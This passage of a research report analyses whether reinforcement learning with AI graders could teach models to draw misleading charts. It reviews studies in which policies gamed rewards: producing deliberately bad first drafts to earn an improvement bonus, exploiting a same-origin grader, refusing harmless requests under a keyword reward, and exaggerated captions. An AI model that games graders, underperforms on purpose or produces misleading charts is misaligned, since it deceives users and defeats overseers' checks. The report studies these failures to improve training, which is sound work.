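If the starting policy truncates 5% of its charts, its odds of truncating are 1 to 19. With a bonus of d = 0.5 and β = 0.1, those odds increase by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, to 7.8 to 1, so the best policy truncates about 89% of its charts. It doesn't truncate all of them because going from 89% to 100% would add 0.057 to the average reward but 0.069 to the penalty.

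A penalty for truncation comes straight off the bonus:

| Penalty for truncation | Net bonus | Share of charts truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.9% |

If the penalty is even slightly larger than the bonus, training makes truncation rarer. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the bonus for a chart trick.

The value of β matters as much as the bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used, and at that setting a bonus of 0.005 has the same effect as the 0.5 bonus in the example. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that developers now use a small fixed β or none, and that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 to K3 omit the penalty. In an idealised model of training without the penalty, the odds keep moving towards the higher-scoring output for as long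 as training continues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this pressure comes from maximising average reward itself, and that the penalty "merely opposes" it.

But the formula describes the best possible policy, and a real run may stop far from it. Lambert also reports that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting policy even without a penalty. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of change than for its size.

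The starting rate also affects how quickly the trick can turn up in training. If a policy truncates 5% of its charts, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one truncated chart. If it truncates 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will. If it never truncates charts, no bonus can make it start, because multiplying zero by exp(d/β) still gives zero.

### How often models draw misleading charts

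Models can draw misleading charts on request. In ChartAttack, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues gave open coding models a bar or line chart's data and formatting as text, along with a question and its correct answer. The model chose one or more of 11 tricks, changed the formatting but not the data, and wrote down the wrong answer the chart was meant to cause.

All 19 models that then read the charts did worse on the misleading versions. On charts from PlotQA, the source of the examples shown to the coding models, average accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points, with drops for individual models ranging from 4.4 to 26.6 points. On two other chart collections, it fell by 11.5 and 12.3 points. The charts also misled people. In a study with 48 participants, those who saw honest charts throughout answered 88.3% of the later questions correctly, compared with 71.9% for those switched to misleading charts.

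These results probably overstate how much the tricks would mislead models on ordinary charts. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues kept only the test charts on which a trick had made at least two of three models go wrong. The largest drops on PlotQA came from stacking bars (41.5 points) and adding a third dimension (30.6 points), which are not among the three tricks that concern us most. Truncation had only a modest effect on the other two collections.

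The coding models' skill also added little. One reader's accuracy fell by 25.3 points when a coding model chose the tricks and by 22.7 points when a program picked them at random. Most of that 2.6-point difference came from tricks with a setting to choose, such as where to cut the axis. So a policy that found a trick by chance could get much of the same effect.

ChartAttack shows what models can do when asked for a misleading chart, but what they do unasked matters more for training. The best evidence on this comes from *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 people with no training in visualisation used ChatGPT to explore data on films or cars. Three researchers examined the 178 charts ChatGPT drew and recorded 50 cases of truncated axes, or 28% of the charts if each case is a separate chart.

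That doesn't mean 28% of the charts were misleading. Lee and colleagues don't break that percentage down by chart type, and many of their tasks called for line charts or scatter plots, where there is often good reason not to start an axis at zero. Matplotlib's defaults could explain many of the cases, because they often truncate the axes of line charts and scatter plots but not those of bar charts. A truncated bar chart like the home-sales one normally takes an extra instruction, so it is probably rarer. Scaling bubbles by radius also takes an extra step, because the size setting in Matplotlib's scatter plots controls area.

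The starting rate probably varies between models too. Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening prompts from the 60 sessions. ChatGPT's charts from those prompts averaged 2.47 design flaws each, Claude's 1.05 and Gemini's 0.72. These counts include flaws such as missing units, and there is no separate comparison for truncation.

An earlier audit found the same habit in other models. For *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) had eight models plot official Dutch statistics. They say a common flaw was not starting the vertical axis at zero, which exaggerated minor fluctuations, but they don't say how common it was.

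There is therefore good evidence that models sometimes truncate an axis unprompted, at least on some kinds of chart. Neither audit gives a rate for distorted bubbles or misleading dual axes. A prompt could also make distortion more common. In 17 of the 60 ChatGPT sessions, people asked for a chart that made a pattern stand out, such as the difference between regions. Lee and colleagues consider such requests a risk, but the charts from those sessions were no worse on most measures of quality.

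### When the caption exaggerates

A policy can also exaggerate in words. The caption "Home sales more than doubled" matches the bars in the home-sales chart, although sales rose by only 5.1%. Whether a grader accepts the caption depends on what it has to check it against:

| What the grader has | Likely verdict on "more than doubled" |
|---|---|
| The text alone | Accepts it if it sounds plausible |
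| The truncated chart, judged by its shapes | Accepts it, because the bars agree |
| The truncated chart, read from its axis | Rejects it |
| An honest chart of the same data | Rejects it, because the bars are nearly equal |
| The sales figures | Rejects it if it does the calculation |

A policy may also write "more than doubled" when it describes a truncated chart that someone else made, because it has misread the chart. A grader that makes the same mistake will mark this false caption as correct and the accurate one, "rose by about 5%", as wrong. The reward for the false caption could be much larger than the bonus for a more striking picture, because all the marks for accuracy may depend on it. The risk is higher when the policy and the grader are closely related models, which are likely to share weaknesses.

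Vague captions are harder to catch than false numbers. A grader with the sales figures can show that "more than doubled" is false, but "rose sharply" has no agreed threshold. Training with a strict check on numbers could therefore push a policy from false numbers towards strong adjectives. ChatGPT already describes broad patterns, in terms such as "sharp decrease", more often than it states specific facts, such as the highest value (53 of its 178 charts, compared with 9). Gemini and Claude gave specific facts in most of their responses, although Claude also overstated some findings.

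A truncated chart may also earn a bonus only when paired with a caption that overstates the difference, if the grader marks down truncated charts whose accurate captions seem to contradict them. Truncation can then spread during training even if it lowers the score on average.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies why models learn to agree with users' mistakes and derives the exact condition for training to make a behaviour more common. In this report's notation, the average of exp(R/β) must be higher for outputs that show the behaviour than for those that don't. Comparing average rewards gives the right answer only when training changes the policy slightly. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones, because the exponential magnifies them.

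Suppose reports with honest charts score 0.6, and reports with truncated charts score 0.5 if the caption is accurate and 1.0 if it says that sales soared. If a tenth of the truncated charts have the exaggerated caption, reports with truncated charts average 0.55, less than those with honest charts. But if the policy truncates 5% of its charts before training and β = 0.1, the best policy truncates 23%, and 94% of those have the exaggerated caption. Training can therefore increase truncation even when a test finds that truncated charts score lower on average.

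### Graders that see the code or the data

Developers who train models to draw charts usually have the code and often the data, so the grader needn't rely on the picture. Suleymanli and colleagues graded charts this way, though with people rather than a model. Their checklist had 22 yes-or-no items: eight on the visual design, seven on the code and seven on the data. Checking the code and the data removes most of the opportunity to fool the grader with a distorted chart. But failing a check also has to lower the score enough to discourage distortion. If a truncated axis failed one of the eight visual items, and the three parts counted equally, the chart would lose 1/24 of the total, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any larger gain elsewhere would outweigh that loss.

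A training rubric can also name particular tricks. If truncated bars are a known problem, for example, the rubric can attach a heavy penalty to them. Seto and colleagues argue that a model used to evaluate charts should give good feedback without prompts that point it towards such tricks. That is a sensible standard for a general critic, but a developer has no reason to leave these hints out of a training rubric.

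How well a penalty for truncation works depends on how accurately the detector identifies truncated charts. If it catches a share q of truncated charts and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, a penalty c for each flagged chart lowers the relative reward for truncation by only c × (q − f). The best general detector in the tweet study described earlier flagged misleading charts at most 23 percentage points more often than honest ones. With a gap of 23 points, canceling a bonus of 0.5 would take a penalty of almost 2.2, more than twice the full range of a 0-to-1 score.

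A rule that reads the axis directly should do far better. Tonglet and colleagues designed their linter's rules to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some tricks. That protects honest charts, but the effect on training depends on which tricks the rules miss. Suppose a rule catches 90% of truncated charts, the penalty is 0.6 and the bonus is 0.5. If the misses are random, truncation falls from 5% to 3.4% in the running example. If the rule always misses the same kind of chart, such as one with unusual tick labels, that kind keeps its full bonus. The best policy then truncates 44% of its charts, nearly all of them of that kind.

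Developers could instead train the grader to resist the tricks. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to answer questions about misleading charts. On new charts from the same source, its accuracy rose from 26% to 69% for charts with truncated axes but fell from 77% to 66% for honest charts. On the two other collections, its accuracy for charts with truncated axes stayed at 19% on one and fell from 67% to 44% on the other. A grader trained this way could seem to resist the tricks when tested on charts from its training source but still be fooled by charts from other sources.

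Dual axes are harder to forbid outright. Lee and colleagues list a dual-axis bar chart among the most effective designs for one of their six tasks, comparing two measures across regions. A rubric that penalised every dual axis would therefore mark down some good charts, but leaving the decision to the grader would bring back the original problem.

### Whether one exaggerated result raises the whole score

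Perhaps the best reason to doubt that training would reward distorted charts is that a grader scores a whole report, and one distorted chart may hardly affect the total. In the experiment by Correll's team, mild axis truncation raised people's ratings by 9% of the scale. If a grader responded as strongly, and the strength of the finding made up a tenth of the score, the distortion would add roughly 0.9% of the scale to the total.

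When β, which sets the penalty for leaving the starting policy, is 0.1, a bonus that small raises the share of truncated charts only from 5% to 5.4%. When β is 0.001, the best policy truncates 99.8% of its charts. The objection is therefore strong when the penalty is large, but it weakens as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Even then, training would have to pick out a difference of 0.009 amid all the other variation in scores. If the scores of comparable reports vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a researcher would need about 1,900 pairs to detect the difference reliably. That is a lot for an experiment but not for a training run. Lambert shows a run with about a million attempts, in which a policy that truncated 5% of its charts would draw 50,000 truncated ones.

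## Training runs with visual rewards

Researchers have trained models on rewards for redrawing charts, answering questions about charts and describing other images. Several of these models learned to raise their reward without doing the task better. In one case, the most relevant here, the policy drew charts and a vision-language model scored them. But none of the papers on these runs reports a policy that learned to truncate an axis, distort areas or misuse a dual axis because doing so earned a higher score.

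### A deliberately weak reward

Yao and colleagues tried to produce reward hacking under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on questions about images. The models were supposed to answer these questions but refuse dangerous requests. Each model first learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then went through reinforcement learning.

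The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the request was risky and whether the response contained a refusal phrase. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless request earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. If a model puts the chance of risk at p, refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing earns more whenever p is above one third. Because the reward ignored the image and the content of the answer, right and wrong answers to a harmless question both earned 1.5 points, minus a small penalty for each word.

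A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the oracle, standing in for the true objective. It was given the image, the question and a reference response, and it labeled whether each output was a hack, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. After RL, the smallest model hacked on 42.6% of the clear-cut test questions and the largest on 18.3%. The oracle also scored each model's responses from before and after RL, and the largest model's response scored lower after RL on 54.9% of the questions. Adding a comparison with the words of the reference answer cut the hacking rate to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

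Yao and colleagues chose a model as the oracle because people could not have checked so many outputs. The oracle had more information than the rewards used, so it could easily catch a needless refusal. Any mistake the oracle shared with the policy would have gone unnoticed.

### What the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate measures

A model that fails after RL may have failed before it too. To isolate the effect of training, Yao and colleagues introduced the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR), which is the hacking rate among outputs that earned more reward than the same model's output before RL. They compare it with the hacking rate among all outputs. By Bayes' rule,

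NRFR / overall hacking rate = P(reward rose, given a hack) / P(reward rose).

An NRFR above the overall rate therefore means that the reward rose more often for hacks than for outputs in general. Yao and colleagues found this for their smallest and largest models under both rewards described above, and concluded that RL creates new failures.

The NRFR can't establish that, because it is calculated without checking whether the earlier output was also a hack. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are hacks, and the reward rose on 50, of which 30 are hacks. The NRFR is 60%, compared with an overall hack rate of 40%. It would still be 60% if all 30 had been hacks before RL and had gained reward only by losing a few words. The drop in the oracle's scores is better evidence that training did harm. The NRFR does detect a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The same ratio would work for chart tricks, with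 truncated charts in place of hacks.

### Rewards for the form of a chart answer

In the chart experiment, the smallest model was rewarded only for putting its answers to questions about charts in the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting level, and its accuracy to 1.1 times the starting level. Yao and colleagues calculate that accuracy improved by 0.172 for each unit of reward gained, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 when the rewards also checked the answer.

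This is a mild case of reward hacking. The reward had no accuracy component, and accuracy still improved slightly, though less than the reward did. The reward's 4.7-fold rise, from 0.2 to 0.94, also depends on its starting point, since the same gain from 0.5 would be only a 2.5-fold rise. No grader looked at a chart, so the experiment can't show whether a picture would fool one. It does give a good reason not to take a rising reward as proof that a model reads charts better.

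Checking only the answer leaves a different gap, because a model that answers a chart question correctly gets the same reward whether its explanation is accurate or cites a bar that doesn't exist. RL also reinforces the whole output, not just the part that earned the reward, so invented evidence that happens to accompany correct answers becomes more likely too.

An obvious remedy is to reward the evidence as well, which Yao and colleagues tried in two ways. For the safety questions, they listed the visible things in each image, about 19 on average, and a program added a bonus for mentioning them. The bonus grew with the square root of the share mentioned, so naming five of 19 earned about half the maximum. The program also subtracted points for words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer. Hacking became slightly more common at every model size, rising from 25.5% to 27.7%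 for the smallest and from 11.9% to 14.1% for the largest. The program could reward a response for mentioning a knife even if it said nothing true about it, and could penalize an accurate description for using an unlisted word.

For the chart questions, Qwen3-VL-235B instead looked at the picture and judged whether it supported the response. Under its instructions, merely listing objects didn't count. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

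A model-based verifier has an advantage over a keyword program because it can check relationships as well as words. For the home-sales chart, a keyword program would accept the false sentence "sales more than doubled from 2015 to 2016" because it contains both years and the word "sales". A model can catch the error by comparing the bars with the axis, but one that judges only by the bars' heights will accept the sentence too.

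Yao and colleagues conclude that whether rewarding evidence helps depends on how reliable the verifier is. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate reliability, because the keyword program checked safety questions and the model, Qwen3-VL-235B, checked chart questions. The same model was also the oracle that judged whether the policy was hacking. A policy trained against that model was likely to show some improvement even if the policy's evidence had become no more accurate.

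The training algorithm also affected hacking rates. In a stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost at least 1. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO, the group comparison described in the first section, and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The researchers think dividing by the standard deviation dilutes extreme rewards, but it can also magnify slight preferences, such as one for truncated charts.

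### Why a reference chart blocks most tricks

In chart-to-code training, the policy writes code to reproduce a reference chart. This leaves little room for chart tricks, because a copy with a truncated axis visibly differs from an honest reference, however convincing the copy looks.

The rewards that Tang and colleagues used show how large the penalty could be. Their rule-based reward averages four scores, for chart type, layout, text and colour. The text score covers all the text that the program draws, including the axis tick labels. Suppose the reference has a title, two years and tick labels at 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, while the copy has the same title and years but tick labels at 15,000, 15,500, 16,000 and 16,500. Four of the seven pieces of text match, so the text score is about 0.57 and the rule-based reward drops by about 0.11. That reward has a weight of 0.8, so the total reward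 falls by about 0.09. If the model-based grader, which has a weight of 0.1, gave the copy 20 extra points out of 100, it would restore only 0.02.

The grader alone would offer less protection. Its instructions exclude tick labels from the text score, and its data score depends on how closely the "data trends" match and whether the number of data groups is right, so a copy with the right shapes but the wrong numbers could score well. A chart trick does almost the reverse, keeping the data but changing the shapes.

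A reference chart also doesn't prevent a policy from learning to truncate axes. If the reference has a truncated axis, a good copy has one too, and the policy earns its reward without fooling the grader. Training on many such charts could make the policy truncate more often when it later draws its own charts. That would raise the starting rate of truncation, and the effect of any later bonus for truncating depends on that rate.

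### Small weights and bad first drafts

Tang and colleagues varied the grader's weight in the reward and tested the resulting policies on ChartMimic, a standard set of charts to copy. In each run, the output's format made up 0.1 of the total weight.

| Weight of rules | Weight of grader | Rule-based test score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
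| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Giving the grader a weight of 0.1 raised GPT-4o's score by 5.1 points, and giving it more weight added little. When several attempts earn the same rule-based reward, the grader's small contribution decides which of them training reinforces. This helped here because the grader penalised faults that the rules missed, such as overlapping text. But a grader's bias could spread in the same way wherever the rules don't counteract it, so keeping the grader's weight low may protect against it less than it seems to.

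The clearest hack in these experiments exploited a bonus in the reward, not the grader. Tang and colleagues had the policy draw a chart, look at the result and write a second draft. To encourage improvement, they tried adding a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second draft scored higher than the first.

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts that ran | 91.8% | 64.5% |
| Score of first drafts | 81.8 | 66.7 |
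| Score of second drafts | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Charts that improved | 3.4% | 87.5% |

The policy had learned to write bad first drafts, so a very high share of its charts improved in the second draft, although the final charts were hardly any better. Training would reinforce a weak first draft whenever a better second draft followed, so the policy need not have planned this, though Tang and colleagues describe the bad drafts as intentional. Counting the first draft's score at half weight stopped the hack, but the policy then mostly stopped improving its charts and often just repeated its code.

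Human raters also disagreed with the rule-based score, which ranked the final policy above the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. When three people compared the two models' copies of 100 charts, they preferred the larger model's copy 48% of the time and the final policy's 19% of the time, with the rest ties. GPT-4o's scores also favoured the larger model. Training had directly rewarded the rule-based score, so part of the policy's lead on it probably came from learning the rules rather than from drawing better copies.

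### A grader that the policy exploited

The closest case to the one in question is *ViCo* (Duan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which also trains a policy to redraw reference charts and revise its code after seeing the result. The policy started from Qwen3-VL-8B. In one run, the reward was based on a vision-language model's judgment of the copy, and that grader was also Qwen3-VL-8B.

The reward soon rose almost to its maximum, while independent evaluation scores stayed low and flat. The final scores were worse than the ones the policy had before RL:

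| Policy | ChartMimic | RealChart2Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 77.1 | 3.2 |
| After RL with the model as grader | 72.3 | 2.8 |
| After RL with the graph-based reward | 81.5 | 3.4 |

The size of the loss is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 72.8 and 2.6 for the policy before RL. By those figures, the policy performed about as well after training with the grader as before. In either case, the grader's scores showed a large improvement that the other evaluations did not.

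The training curves don't show how the policy got the high rewards, so they aren't evidence that it drew misleading charts. The grader may also have been unusually easy to exploit. Its scores correlated with people's at only 0.425 on charts with simple layouts, compared with 0.712 for GPT-4o, and at 0.184 on charts with complex layouts.

Other runs suggest that a small grader doesn't always lead to this result. Tang and colleagues combined their rules with grading by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, again the policy's own starting model. Compared with the rules alone, this raised GPT-4o's score from 78.6 to 82.6 but lowered the rule-based score from 84.8 to 81.0. The rules may have kept the policy from drifting further. Tang and colleagues suspect that the small grader's mistakes misled the training, since the 72B version lowered the rule-based score by only half a point.

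A program, rather than an AI grader, computes the graph-based reward that Duan and colleagues prefer. It finds the text and shapes in both charts, links them by position, and scores the match on text, layout, style and colour. The researchers extended the training run with this reward to 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and found no divergence between the reward and GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o's score did slip from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. This encouraging result applies only to the graph-based reward, not to the run with the exploited grader.

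Even with a good copying reward, a chart can score well without being true. The policy never receives the data behind the reference, so it invents data that look similar. In one worked example about YouTube channels, the policy proposes in its revision notes to print 0.750 as the value of R², a measure of how well a trend line fits, because the reference shows that number. In another, it decides to draw a trend line from a hand-written equation instead of fitting one to its points. Both choices make sense for a copy, but in a chart of real data they would produce false statistics, and a reward for resemblance would not discourage them.

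### When the grader and the checker share a weakness

Duan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to check for reward hacking over those 2,000 steps. This check works only if GPT-4o notices flaws that the reward misses. If both overrate charts with the same flaw, both scores rise and the problem goes undetected. GPT-4o is a particularly poor check for truncation, which swayed it in both of the large matched-chart studies. A reference chart makes checking easier, but without one, agreement between GPT-4o and another vision-language model would be weak evidence that a chart is not misleading.

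*CharTide* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to make grading more objective. GPT-5 wrote ten questions with answers about each reference chart, on details such as the title, legend and numerical trends. During training, a smaller model with fixed weights, called the Inspector, answered the questions by looking at the copy made by the model being trained. The reward was the share of questions the Inspector answered correctly, plus a score for visual similarity.

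With a fixed answer key, a trick that fools the grader can lower the policy's reward. Suppose the reference is the honest home-sales chart, the answer in the key is a rise of about 5%, and the policy draws a copy with a truncated axis. An Inspector that relies on the shapes will answer that sales more than doubled, which doesn't match the key, so the policy loses reward. A misreading can increase the reward only if the key contains the same mistake or if there is no key, as when a grader rates how good a chart is.

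The answer key could contain the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues kept a chart only if the Inspector, working from the original, correctly answered at least nine of the chart's ten questions, and about 20,000 of 30,000 charts passed. If only one of the two models misreads a truncated axis in the original, their answers differ and the filter counts an error, but if both misread it in the same way, their answers agree and the question passes. The filter therefore removes many mistakes made by only one model but keeps shared mistakes, which chart tricks tend to cause.

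To compare the set questions with an ordinary overall score, Zheng and colleagues had the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, provide each kind of reward:

| Policy | Rule-based test score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 79.3 | 86.4 |
| Overall score from the grader | 79.9 | 89.0 |
| Set questions | 80.4 | 89.3 |
| Visual similarity and overall score | 80.3 | 90.9 |
| Visual similarity and set questions | 81.7 | 91.6 |

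The set questions did slightly better in both comparisons, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the instability of overall scoring. The overall score alone still improved the policy on both tests, unlike in the run where the grader was the policy's own starting model. In this study the grader was a 30B model and the policy a 7B one, which may have made the grader harder to exploit, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

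Zheng and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. They divided the reward by the share of programs that ran, found that the result kept rising, and concluded that this "strongly refutes" hacking. But this rules out only one kind of hacking, in which a policy raises its average reward by writing more code that runs. The reward still comes partly from the Inspector, so the result would also rise if the policy had learned to fool the Inspector. The improvement in GPT-4o's score is better evidence against hacking, though GPT-4o may share some of the Inspector's weaknesses.

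### Rewards for reading charts

A model that writes about charts can be rewarded for how it reads the chart as well as for its answer. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models to name the chart type, write out the data table, reason in steps and then answer. They rewarded each part. For the table, a model earned credit for the share of correct column names and the share of correct cells, plus 0.5 for any table in a valid format.

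This should discourage reading a chart by its shape, because a model can't fill in the home-sales table without using the axis. But the formula has two gaps. It still gives the 0.5 to a valid table full of wrong numbers, and it doesn't penalize extra column names, so a long list of guesses could earn full credit for the names. Sinha and colleagues argue that policies can game rewards based only on final answers, but their main results don't show a policy exploiting either gap.

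The trained model gave more correct answers than the untrained model did when prompted for the same parts, but, puzzlingly, its tables were further from the reference tables in most cases. The table error below adds the share of missing column names to the share of wrong cells, so lower is better.

| Test set | Correct answers, before → after | Table error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 73.1% → 84.6% | 0.46 → 0.49 |
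| PlotQA | 52.7% → 78.7% | 0.65 → 1.03 |
| EvoChart | 29.6% → 53.4% | 0.99 → 1.22 |
| ChartFC | 69.2% → 77.6% | 0.65 → 0.20 |

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the EvoChart tables were better than those of a model trained only on worked examples, which had an error of 1.28. But if the trained model's answers had depended closely on its tables, we would expect both to improve together. Some of the extra error may be superficial, because the measure requires exact matches and one misplaced column can make a whole row wrong. The model may also have written the tables partly to satisfy the required format rather than to work out its answers.

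The training tables weren't true data either. The researchers had no reliable source of tables for all the charts, so they had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write them. Their main policy was a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, so the reward could favour any misreading that the two models share.

A later version of the work, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026), also checked the numbers cited in the model's reasoning. On EvoChart, the share of cited numbers with no match in the reference table fell from 31% for the untrained model to 18% after RL. This is an improvement, but a number counts as supported if it is within 5% of any cell in the table, so a model could read the wrong line and still pass.

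The same paper gives an example of why more reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more checking. A model trained on worked examples misread a value of 21% as 14%, then added "verification" steps that confirmed the 14% without going back to the chart. A grader that gave marks for showing verification would have rewarded those steps. The model hadn't been through RL, so a model can invent support for an answer before any reward reinforces the habit.

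### Earlier warnings from other tasks

Before these chart experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback could make a model's answers more convincing to people without making them correct more often. The tasks involved text and code, and the graders who were misled were human.

Later work found related problems in other settings. Yao and colleagues cite Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2026), who found that RL made reasoning models exploit badly specified tasks more often. They also cite Hong and colleagues (2026), who found that image generators could exploit a reward for beauty or one for consistency, and that combining several rewards only partly solved the problem. The developers of VLM-R1, a method for training vision-language models, saw reward hacking in object detection.

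The work on image generators may be the most relevant to charts, because its rewards combined beauty with consistency, much as rubrics for figures often combine appearance with accuracy. An accuracy criterion helps only if the grader can tell when a chart violates it.

### The closest existing set-up

Duan and colleagues' run with Qwen3-VL-8B as the grader comes closest to testing whether training teaches chart tricks. The policy drew charts, a model with the same origins judged the pictures, and the reward rose without a matching rise in quality. The main difference from such a test is that the policy had to copy a reference. To make chart tricks possible, the researchers would have had to give the policy a table of data and ask for a clear or convincing chart, with no reference for the grader to consult.

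The scores reported for the chart-drawing runs also don't include how often the policy's axes started above zero before and after training, which would be the most direct measure of truncation. A copying score would count some of these changes as mismatches, but it would mix them with errors in colour, layout and text. In any of these runs, the policy could therefore have started truncating axes slightly more often without the change appearing in the results.
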